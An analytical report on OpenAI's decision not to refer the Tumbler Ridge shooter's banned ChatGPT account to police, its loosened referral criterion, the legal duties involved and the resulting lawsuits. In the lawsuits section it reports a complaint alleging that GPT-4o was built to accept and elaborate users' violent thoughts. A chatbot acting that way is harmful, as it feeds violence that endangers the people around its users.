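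On this evidence, a referral would probably have led to a police visit, which could well have put the family's guns out of Van Rootselaar's reach for a while. It is doubtful that they would have stayed out of reach until February, because that required either a determined parent or a court order that lasted beyond the summer. OpenAI's decision deprived the police of a real chance to prevent the attack, but nobody can say that the chance was better than even. Eby's remark that the company seemed to have had the opportunity to prevent the killings is fair if he meant a chance of that kind, but too strong if he meant that a call would have stopped them.

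Much of the uncertainty is about facts the police already have. They have not published what officers found or did on the spring 2025 visit, or whether anyone asked about guns at the time. The warrant papers record traces on four guns, but the details are blacked out, and the RCMP has argued that releasing more could inspire copycats. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026) described the analysis of her devices and online accounts as still under way in July. In a 23 September letter, RCMP commissioner Mike Duheme again declined to discuss the guns, according to The Canadian Press' *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (2026).

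The most useful missing document is the court file on the return of the seized guns. If a judge ordered their return in the winter of 2025–26, the court did so without seeing chats that OpenAI had held since June, which makes the case that a referral would have mattered much stronger. If the guns had already been returned by August 2024, the police would have had to seize them again from an owner who had already won them back once.

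## The revised criterion, which needs no stated target, means or time

OpenAI loosened the threshold at some point after it banned Van Rootselaar's first account. Its reviewers no longer have to find a target, a means and a time in a user's chats before the company can refer the user to police. OpenAI now makes many times more referrals than it reportedly used to, though the looser criterion is only one of several likely causes.

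### What OpenAI changed

In her February 2026 letter, O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts to refine its criteria. She said the company had made them "more flexible" because a user may leave out the target, means and timing of an attack even when there "may be potential risk of imminent violence". Mental-health and behavioural experts were also helping to assess difficult cases, she wrote.

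The experts may matter as much as the new wording. OpenAI had said only that its 2025 reviewers were trained on its usage policies, and a psychiatrist is probably better than a policy reviewer at telling a fantasy from an intention. But O'Leary didn't name the experts or say whether they can overrule the staff. The experts also see a case only if someone at OpenAI has already recognised it as difficult.

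By April, the most worrying cases, which OpenAI described as "a limited subset", went to a deeper investigation that used "structured criteria". In a structured assessment, all reviewers answer the same questions about a case. This makes decisions more consistent and shows where reviewers disagree, but it doesn't settle how bad the answers have to be before someone calls the police.

O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked. These contacts do not change who meets the threshold, but they should help referrals reach the right people faster. That would have been useful in June 2025, when the chats could have spent weeks passing between agencies.

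### The missing date

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol over the "past several months" and had brought in the experts "several months ago", but she did not say when the more flexible criteria took effect. Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it had asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect, and that the company had not answered similar questions the day before.

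OpenAI must have changed its criteria between the ban in June 2025 and the letter of 26 February 2026. O'Leary's wording suggests the autumn of 2025, although OpenAI may have made the changes in stages, some of them closer to the letter. If the criteria changed in the autumn, the shooting didn't prompt the change. O'Leary described it as part of "ongoing improvements" and gave no particular cause. OpenAI already had enough reason to change the criteria by then. It had found the Florida State University suspect's account in April 2025, and its staff had disagreed over Van Rootselaar in June. The meeting at which employees used about ten real cases to set criteria, which The Wall Street Journal dated to the summer, may have been part of the same work.

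If OpenAI changed the rule in the autumn, the new rule was in force for several months before the attack, and by OpenAI's own later account it should have reported the banned user under that rule. Nobody seems to have gone back to her case. In March 2026, Altman agreed to apply the new standards retroactively and to send the RCMP any cases OpenAI had missed, according to a statement by Solomon reported by Global News. He probably would not have needed to promise this if OpenAI had reviewed its old cases when it changed the rule.

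Rereading only the cases in which staff had argued about calling the police, including Van Rootselaar's, would have taken much less work than rereading every old ban. A referral in October 2025 would still have given the RCMP about four months to act, though it would have come after the best time to step in, since she had allegedly taken the family's guns by August.

The date also matters for her second account. If OpenAI's software flagged that account during the winter, the reviewers should have been using the looser criterion.

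### What still makes a risk imminent

OpenAI no longer requires a user to state a target, means or time, but it kept the word "imminent". When a user hasn't mentioned a time, a reviewer needs other evidence that violence is close, and OpenAI has not published what counts as such evidence. The rule can be read in at least four ways.

The revision may have changed only the evidence needed to show that violence is imminent. On this reading, the violence must still be close, but a reviewer can infer this from signs other than a stated date, such as a user giving away his dog or asking how quickly the police respond to a particular address.

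"Imminent" could also mean that the person is ready to act. A man who wants to kill his neighbour and keeps a loaded rifle by the door could do it tonight or next spring, depending only on when he decides to. Calling this risk imminent stretches the word, though most people in the neighbour's position would accept it.

O'Leary's phrase "potential risk" allows a looser reading. A risk is already only a possibility, and "potential" weakens the requirement further. Reviewers who took the phrase literally would refer anyone who seemed serious about an attack unless the chats suggested that it was a long way off. A user's silence about timing, which counted against a referral in 2025, would no longer do so.

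Or the word "imminent" may no longer limit referrals, so that OpenAI refers every user who seems serious, including one who writes that he will attack in a year.

OpenAI's wording best supports the reading that only the evidence reviewers need has changed. O'Leary wrote that users might not discuss the target, means or time, but she still had reviewers look for imminent violence. In April OpenAI added that a user might not "explicitly" discuss these details, which suggests that reviewers should look for them in what the user implies. The word "potential", which appears in both versions, supports a looser reading. Nothing in either text suggests that imminence is a formality, although OpenAI might be keeping the word mainly to reassure its customers.

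It is also unclear how much a user can leave out, since a person who doesn't discuss "the target, means, and timing" may have omitted one of the three or all of them. The case for a referral is much stronger when someone names a victim and a weapon but no day than when someone gives no details.

### The attack fantasies again

The discussion of the 2025 rule included an invented user who spent several evenings describing attacks on crowds but gave no sign of when he might act or whether he had a gun. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have banned him without telling the police. The table shows how each reading of the revised criterion would apply to him and to the man who had bought a knife to stab his former manager but gave no date.

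| What "imminent" requires | Days of attack fantasies | Threat to stab a former manager |
|---|---|---|
| Violence is close, as shown by a date or by indirect signs | Ban, no referral | Referral if the reviewer treats buying the knife as a sign |
| The user is ready to act | No referral unless he turns out to have guns | Referral |
| Nothing suggests that the attack is far off | Referral if he seems serious | Referral |
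| Nothing beyond serious intent | Referral if he seems serious | Referral |

The manager is safer under every reading of "imminent" than she was in 2025, when her case could miss the threshold because no date was stated. The fantasist's case still depends on what OpenAI means by the word. An expert might notice details that a policy reviewer would miss, such as scenes that move from an invented city to the user's own, and treat them as signs that he is getting closer to acting. If the chats contain no such signs, a reviewer who looks for indirect evidence of timing has to reach the same answer as before.

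### Would OpenAI report the June account today?

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to police "if it were discovered today". This is hard to reconcile with the most natural reading of her criterion, because nothing published from that account indicates that an attack was close, and the attack came eight months later. Either the unpublished chats contain signs of timing that the reviewers missed, or OpenAI now refers people who seem serious even when it doesn't know when they might act. The second explanation is more likely, because O'Leary still maintained that staff had found no credible and imminent planning in what they could see. OpenAI's practice is therefore probably looser than its wording.

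Outsiders have not been able to test the claim. In March, BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that OpenAI had not shown the conversations to the public or to the Canadian government. Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, told Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, that the province had also asked for them and the company had refused, adding, "We should all be asking them why." Once the court releases most of the logs on 8 December, readers can compare them with the published wording, but not with the structured criteria, which OpenAI has kept private.

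Those readers will know what Van Rootselaar went on to do, as OpenAI did when it decided that the account would now qualify for referral. A fairer test would be to remove identifying details from these chats, mix them with several hundred others that the software flagged in June 2025, and give them all to reviewers who did not recognise Van Rootselaar's. If the reviewers picked out Van Rootselaar but also half of the other users, O'Leary's claim would be true but much less impressive. She did not describe how the company had reached its conclusion.

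### From a few dozen a year to more than 200 in a quarter

Before the change, OpenAI reportedly made between 15 and 30 referrals a year. In a post of 30 October 2026, the company announced that it had made over 200 in the third quarter alone. Even 200 a quarter would come to 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

The revised criterion probably doesn't account for all of the increase in referrals. If ChatGPT has more users than it did, more of them will write about violence, and the same rule will produce more referrals. OpenAI's detection has probably improved as well. In April OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge over a long conversation, and O'Leary had promised to reassess the settings of the software that flags accounts. Staff may also apply the criterion more readily after eight deaths and many lawsuits. The retroactive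 review that Altman promised could have added old cases to the total, if OpenAI was still working through them in the summer.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the number of users has doubled and the software now catches three times as large a share of the worrying chats. Together, those changes would multiply referrals by six. The revised criterion and everything else would then account for a four- to ninefold increase, which is large but far less than 53-fold.

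The two figures may not count the same things. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. A single quarter may also be unusual. Quarterly counts from the second half of 2025 would be far more useful, because user growth could not easily explain a jump around the date of the change. An even better test would be for OpenAI's reviewers to apply both the old and the new criteria to the same sample of flagged chats.

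The new figure of about two referrals a day worldwide is too low to support the fear that a lower bar would overwhelm the police with reports. If every referral went to the United States, each state would receive about 16 a year on average. The count does not measure whether the referrals are worth the officers' time.

### The Brazil and Florida cases

OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as evidence.

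One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Rijo summarises it from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. Over two months, the farmer allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

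His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is true, it is a serious flaw in the referral. A user who writes "yes, do that one" may be accepting a plan that the chatbot proposed or choosing an ending for a story, and investigators would need the chatbot's replies to tell which. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to judge a message by the conversation around it, so they would have had context that the police did not. The missing replies could also have made him look worse, for instance if ChatGPT had urged him to stop and he had carried on.

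The dates show this case is not among the 200. If the farmer spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August, the police arrested him around 20 June, and OpenAI must have reported him before that, in the second quarter. The case can still illustrate what a referral does, but not what the third-quarter referrals achieved.

Rijo reports only that the Florida case involves cyberstalking in South Palm Beach and that the television station WPBF covered it. It may be the case, covered by the Palm Beach Post, of the former Goldman Sachs analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. If so, it is weak evidence that the revised criterion helps, because his chats were detailed enough for OpenAI to report him under the old one.

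The Brazilian case is a better test of the change, since the farmer allegedly named his victims but the summary mentions no date. The case is unresolved, and he may have been about to kill his son, in which case nobody will regret the 54 days. Even if both cases were clear successes, they would be weak evidence that the company's referrals work, because there are only two and the company picked them to show that.

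### Steps short of a referral

In the October post, OpenAI also announced measures that apply before anyone considers calling the police. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons the attackers used and how they got them.

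In June 2025, OpenAI had no option milder than a ban. It can now pause an account, but the user can still open another one or switch to another company's chatbot, just as after a ban.

A change to parental alerts looks more promising. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their child's, and since July 2026 OpenAI has told linked parents when it closes a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI closed her first account. If the alert had existed then and her mother had linked their accounts, OpenAI would have told the one person who could have moved the guns that day. A teenager planning an attack is unlikely to invite a parent to link accounts, so the alert will probably miss many of the users who matter most. But when accounts are linked, it reaches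 a parent without a reviewer having to decide whether an attack is imminent.

### British Columbia's complaint about the promises

Solomon welcomed O'Leary's promises but complained that OpenAI had not explained in detail how it would carry them out, Global News reported. Eby called them "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge". Altman met both men in March, and BetaKit observed that his offers closely mirrored the letter. The main addition was the retroactive review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon wanted the review to cover every message flagged in the past year.

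Altman also promised to assess how Canadian privacy, mental-health and police experts could take part in reviewing high-risk Canadian cases, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, but this is not a commitment to include them. Particle News' *Altman to apologize to Tumbler Ridge as Canada presses OpenAI* adds that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would review the referral protocols, though this is weaker evidence because it comes from an aggregator's summary.

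The public record on OpenAI's promised reforms is more mixed than some accounts suggest. When British Columbia sued in September, Sharma said that OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors, families and the town. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) put it more strongly in its summary of the suit, saying the reforms "were never delivered".

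| Promise | When | What OpenAI has since made public |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the referral criteria with Canadian officials and experts | February | Almost the same criteria in April, with no mention of Canada |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | February and March | Nothing in the April post |
| Direct users in distress to local help | February and March | ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, according to the April post |
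| Catch banned users who return | February | The April post mentions steps to stop new accounts, without figures |
| Be open about referrals to police | February | One quarterly total, and a report due in early 2027 |
| Review previously flagged cases | March | No result in the April post |
| Let the Canadian AI Safety Institute review the protocols | March | Nothing in the April post |

"Never delivered" is therefore too strong, at least if OpenAI's description of its crisis resources is accurate. OpenAI may also have kept some of the other promises in private. The RCMP would know whether it has a direct contact at OpenAI, and OpenAI has little reason to publish the details. But the retroactive review is the promise most likely to uncover another dangerous user, and OpenAI could have announced how many cases it had missed without identifying anyone.

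OpenAI's answer to the suit did not help its case. A spokesperson told Weichel that the company "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials" and to continuing its safety work. The spokesperson did not point to promises OpenAI had kept, as a company accused of breaking specific promises normally would. OpenAI may have been holding its evidence for court. The October announcement came five weeks later, so Sharma could not have taken it into account.

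### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027, and a new one every six months. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems. It will also include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

OpenAI will decide which data are relevant. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends, or how often its age-prediction system mistakes an adult for a teenager. It has said it will share "meaningful findings", a commitment it could satisfy with a few well-chosen stories like the two it linked to in October. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already gives the exact number of its child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but the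 only public total for violence is "over 200".

Data on the outcomes of referrals would be more useful than another total. If OpenAI asked police forces what they found after each referral, it could publish how many users had weapons, how many the police considered dangerous, and how many were writing fiction. Those figures would not prove which users would have attacked someone, but they would be the first real numbers for comparing missed attackers with false alarms, a comparison that now relies on invented numbers.

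## Whether the law required a report, and whether it should

OpenAI set its threshold, loosened it and decides how much to publish about it as a matter of company policy. The lawsuits in California raise the question of whether the law also required it to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025. Much of the argument depends on the difference between a permission and a duty. A company with permission to disclose private information can do so without breaking privacy law, but it may also keep quiet. If it has a duty to disclose, keeping quiet is unlawful. OpenAI very probably had permission to call the police if its leaders believed the danger was real and pressing, but it is much harder to show that it had a duty to do so.

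### Permission to tell the police

The main American rule is section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. 2702), which generally bars providers of email and online storage from disclosing the contents of their customers' messages. But a provider may give messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure "without delay".

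OpenAI's threshold closely resembles that exception, with "imminent" in place of "without delay". The statute is broader in that it covers danger to the user as well as to other people. It also protects a provider that acts in good faith but mistakenly, so OpenAI would have taken little legal risk by reporting a doubtful case that it honestly believed was an emergency.

If OpenAI did borrow from the statute, it used the legal limit on what a company may reveal as its test for what it would reveal. A cautious legal department might well do this. But Congress wrote the exception to protect customers' privacy, and it is not obviously suited to identifying future attackers. If OpenAI's revised criterion now leads it to report users who seem serious without knowing when they might act, it will also find it harder to argue that each case required disclosure without delay.

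OpenAI may not need the exception, though. The Act also allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient, and OpenAI could argue that users consent through its terms, or that it is the intended recipient of messages typed into ChatGPT. The Act may not apply at all. The Canadian Press reported that Judge Corley, in her December ruling on the chat logs, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal documents, so another court could reach a different conclusion after fuller argument.

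The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local agency, so the emergency exception, read literally, does not let a company send messages straight to the RCMP. The company could send them to the FBI, which could pass them on. That may be why OpenAI took the Brazilian farmer's case to the FBI.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), normally requires a company to get a person's consent before disclosing information about them. The company can disclose it without consent if someone needs the information because of "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". This exception extends to less serious harm than OpenAI's threshold covers. But the company must then inform the person of the disclosure in writing, without delay, and few police officers would want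 a suspect to be notified before they arrive.

PIPEDA has another exception without that condition. A company may give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that "has been, is being or is about to be committed". Typing violent fantasies in private is usually not an offence, so in a case like Van Rootselaar's the company would probably have to believe that an attack was about to happen, which is close to requiring imminence again.

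Neither exception requires a company to report anyone. OpenAI has always attributed its decision in June to its own threshold, not to privacy law. It did cite British Columbia's privacy law this autumn when it tried to keep the chat logs sealed. Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest.

### Tarasoff and the special relationship

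Courts in both countries start from the rule that people have no general duty to protect a stranger from someone else. A train passenger who overhears two men planning a murder can get off at the next stop and tell no one. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that officers found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

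Her parents sued. The court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

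The court ruled that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though they also knew about Poddar's threat and had questioned him, because they had no special relationship with either of them. This part of the decision helps OpenAI. Even if its staff knew as much as the police did, a company's relationship with one of several hundred million customers looks rather unlike a therapist's with a patient.

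The timing in the case helps the plaintiffs. Poddar made his threat about two months before the killing, and the court did not require the danger to be imminent. If the therapist had strictly applied OpenAI's 2025 threshold, he could have decided in August that no attack was imminent and that he had nothing to report.

California narrowed the duty in a 1985 statute. A psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against "a reasonably identifiable victim". Therapists can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four that do neither. Therapists in those last 21 states may have no such duty even when they hear a patient plan a killing.

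### Lior's case for a duty on AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts should develop a narrow duty for AI companies, similar to the one in *Tarasoff*. She argues that these companies may have information about a coming attack that nobody else has. The reasoning behind *Tarasoff* was that people who have special knowledge of a danger and some responsibility for the person who poses it should not be free to ignore it.

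She also argues that the duty would be easier to impose on a company than on a therapist, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise of confidentiality, while ChatGPT's users have no comparable legal protection. She describes the law correctly, but this lack of protection is an uncomfortable basis for a new duty, because many people would say the law should protect their chats better. Altman argued in July 2025 that conversations with a chatbot about personal problems should have something like the legal privilege that covers conversations with a therapist. If legislators granted that, they would have good reason to include an exception for dangerous users, as they have for therapists' dangerous patients.

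Her other argument is that courts are more familiar with the question a duty to protect raises, which is whether people who had a warning acted reasonably. In a product liability case, a court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product at all and then look for a defect in a system nobody fully understands. Lior applies this argument to a suit against Google over Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after long conversations with the company's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it.

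Lior acknowledges objections to her own proposal and, like Diab, questions whether a company's reviewers can predict violence. The company may also not know whom to protect. Poddar's therapist could work out who the victim was, but if Mother Jones is right about the first account, Van Rootselaar was writing about a famous mall. Its shoppers are not identifiable victims in any ordinary sense, and the people she killed were somewhere else. To cover her case, the law would have to require companies to tell the police about a danger to the public, which is more than California's statute requires of therapists.

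An AI company has millions of users, compared with a therapist's few dozen patients, and Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to watch all of their users and give governments access to what they find. In the United States, such a duty could also damage prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that scans messages because the law compels it may count as the government's agent. A court could then exclude the evidence.

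If a company has a duty only when it knows about a danger, it could also respond by monitoring conversations less, which would be the easiest way to avoid the duty. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness, and she would limit the duty to conversations that a company's software has already flagged. That limit works well for Van Rootselaar's first account, which software flagged and people read. It works less well for the second, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the software flagged anything on it. A company that feared liability could make its software less sensitive, and a court would have trouble telling this apart from an honest effort to reduce false alarms.

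In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided the patients most likely to expose them to a lawsuit. A single comparison of states can't establish the cause, and chatbot users may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test whether a reporting duty saves lives.

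### Smith v. Jones and a danger without a date

The Supreme Court of Canada considered the meaning of "imminent" in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). "Jones", a pseudonym, was charged with aggravated sexual assault on a prostitute. His lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, "Smith", to help prepare his defence. Jones told Smith in detail about a plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside. When Smith later learned that the sentencing judge would not hear about the plan, he asked the courts for permission to disclose it.

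Solicitor-client privilege, which Canadian law protects more strongly than almost any other confidence, covered the interview. The majority still allowed disclosure of the parts relevant to the danger. It considered whether the risk to an identifiable person or group was clear, whether it was a risk of serious bodily harm or death, and whether the danger was imminent. A court can assess clarity by looking for long-range planning, a chosen method and a history of violence. The majority accepted prostitutes in one part of a city as a sufficiently identifiable group.

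The court wrote that an imminent threat must create "a sense of urgency", but that the urgency may relate to "some time in the future". Its example was a prisoner who vows to kill someone when he is released in three years. The danger could be imminent if he makes the threat with such "chilling intensity and graphic detail" that a reasonable bystander would be convinced he would carry it out. A threat made in a brief fit of anger would usually not be enough.

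Under this reading of "imminent", OpenAI's reviewers in June would have asked how convincing and detailed the chats were, and could have found the danger urgent without knowing a date. The man who has bought a knife to stab his former manager would be an easy case. Van Rootselaar's chats would still be harder to judge, because no excerpt that clearly predates the ban shows that kind of detail.

*Smith v. Jones* did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. The psychiatrist asked whether he was allowed to speak, and the court did not decide that he had to. But the decision undermines any claim that a company cannot both require imminence and report people who give no date.

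| Rule | Permission or duty | Harm | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 threshold | Company policy | Serious physical harm to others | Imminent, undefined |
| Stored Communications Act | Permission | Death or serious physical injury to anyone | An emergency that requires disclosure without delay |
| PIPEDA, emergency exception | Permission, with written notice to the person | Threat to life, health or security | An emergency |
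| *Tarasoff* | Duty on therapists | Serious danger of violence | No stated limit |
| *Smith v. Jones* | Permission to override legal privilege | Serious bodily harm or death | Urgent, though possibly years away |

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). These include the seven filed in April, the 30 filed in September, and suits by British Columbia and the local school district. The province's premier, Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. He called this inexcusable and disgraceful, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

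Edelson PC (2026) lists five kinds of claim in the April suits, and OPB reports that the September suits make similar ones. Each needs different proof:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm | Finding a duty, and proving that a report would have made a difference |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act caused the death of a close relative | Depends on proving one of the other wrongs |
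| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knew of the wrong and gave substantial help | Van Rootselaar seems to have chosen the school long after the June review |
| Product liability | ChatGPT is a product with a defect that helped cause the harm | OpenAI says that what ChatGPT writes is protected speech |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost the plaintiff money or property | Leads to court orders and repayment rather than damages |

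The negligence claim is the one that tests the threshold. Under California law, a defendant generally has to protect people from a third party only if it has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, or if it helped create the danger. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on the special relationship. According to McIntyre, Stacey cited the duty California places on psychotherapists in a filing of 29 October and argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. Corley's ruling on the logs gives his argument some factual support, since she described the user as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

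California courts have extended the idea beyond therapists. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. But that duty covers a university's own students, while Stacey is asking for a duty towards people who had no dealings with OpenAI in the matter.

The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. Gebala's complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was "built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", as Brumfiel reported. If a jury accepts that, the families may not need to prove a special relationship. For this argument, the second account, which OpenAI's reviewers may never have seen, matters more than the one they banned.

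Proving causation will also be hard. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's failure more likely than not contributed to the harm. A referral in June would have had a real chance of preventing the attack, but the public evidence does not show that the chance was better than even. The families can strengthen their case if they get the police records, which is one reason the dispute over where to hold the trial matters.

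British Columbia is suing for the costs of recovery, including rebuilding the school, and for a court order that would make OpenAI change how it handles violent chats, according to Tech Times UK. The province may have difficulty getting the money, because American courts have often refused to let governments recover the cost of public services from those who made the services necessary. The order would affect far more people, since a judge would in effect set part of the threshold.

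### OpenAI's defences and the first ruling

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia. In its September motions, it pointed to the witnesses there and argued that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating local companies (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later the province itself sued in California, which makes it harder to argue that the province's interests require a trial in British Columbia.

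The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules. Both sides have a point, since the evidence about the decision is mostly in San Francisco and the evidence about what a report would have achieved is mostly in British Columbia.

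In November OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. They deny having a duty to warn the police, and they answer Stacey by pointing out that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists under California law. That defeats any claim under the 1985 statute. It doesn't fully answer the argument from *Tarasoff*, because the plaintiffs are asking the court to recognise a new special relationship, which it can do without finding that ChatGPT is licensed.

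They also argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has similar doubts about the suits. He told Brumfiel that it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity, and asked whether a lawsuit is "really the right way to regulate speech".

This defence failed to get an earlier case dismissed. A mother had sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her teenage son's suicide, and the judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis of the issue as cursory. Her ruling doesn't bind Corley. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in Bloomberg Government's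 *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that even if a chatbot's output is speech, the Constitution does not protect all speech.

The free-speech defence is much stronger against the product claims, which are based on the words ChatGPT produced, than against the negligence claim that OpenAI should have called the police. The negligence claim concerns what employees did after reading the user's words, so a jury could decide it without finding fault with anything ChatGPT wrote.

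Corley's order to release most of the logs is the most important reported ruling so far, but the requests to dismiss or move the cases appear to be undecided. If she recognises a duty to report, OpenAI will probably appeal, so a firm answer could take years.

### Reporting duties that legislators have drafted

Legislators could settle the question faster, and the Canadian government has already considered a similar duty. In 2021 it consulted on an online-harms law. One option would have required platforms to notify the RCMP if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that certain harmful content reflected "an imminent risk of serious harm to any person or to property". Critics objected to turning platforms into police informants. The government left the idea out of its Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, which it introduced in 2024 and which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Even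 if the proposal had become law and covered chatbots, OpenAI's reviewers would still have had to decide whether a risk was imminent.

In the United States, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr proposed in 2015 requiring internet companies to report any "terrorist activity" they knew of. Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn went further in 2020 with the See Something, Say Something Online Act, which would have required companies to report suspicious messages about major crimes to the Justice Department, much as banks report suspicious transactions. A company that failed to report could have lost its legal immunity for what users post. Congress passed neither bill.

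The European Union does have such a duty. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store material that users provide. A service that learns of information raising a suspicion of "a criminal offence involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person must promptly inform the authorities. The offence may have happened already or be "likely to take place". The article does not require the threat to be imminent. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is debatable, and the law would not have covered a user in British Columbia anyway. But it shows that a legislature can write a reporting duty without the word "imminent", which caused most of the trouble in June 2025.

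American law already has a narrower model, the duty to report known child sexual abuse material. A court can fine a company that knowingly fails to report it, but the statute does not require companies to search for it, which avoids much of the Fourth Amendment problem. The same approach is harder to apply to violence, because a violent chat is seldom evidence of a crime in itself.

### Anthropic's two referrals

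OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also makes these decisions in private. It reported two users of its Claude chatbot to the police within about six weeks in 2026, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), which draws on news reports.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him. A spokesperson for Anthropic described the response as "our safeguards process working as intended", but the delay in notifying the police would have given the man more than three days to act if he had been serious.

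The other user was the Florida woman who now faces a felony charge. Early one Saturday she told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company told the police, who arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

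As reported, both chats involved a target and a weapon but no date. Someone applying OpenAI's 2025 threshold strictly could have declined to report either, though the new gun suggests that an attack was close. Anthropic's practice therefore seems closer to OpenAI's revised criterion. But two cases are weak evidence of where Anthropic sets its threshold, especially since one was a threat against its own chief executive, which it would probably report under almost any rule.

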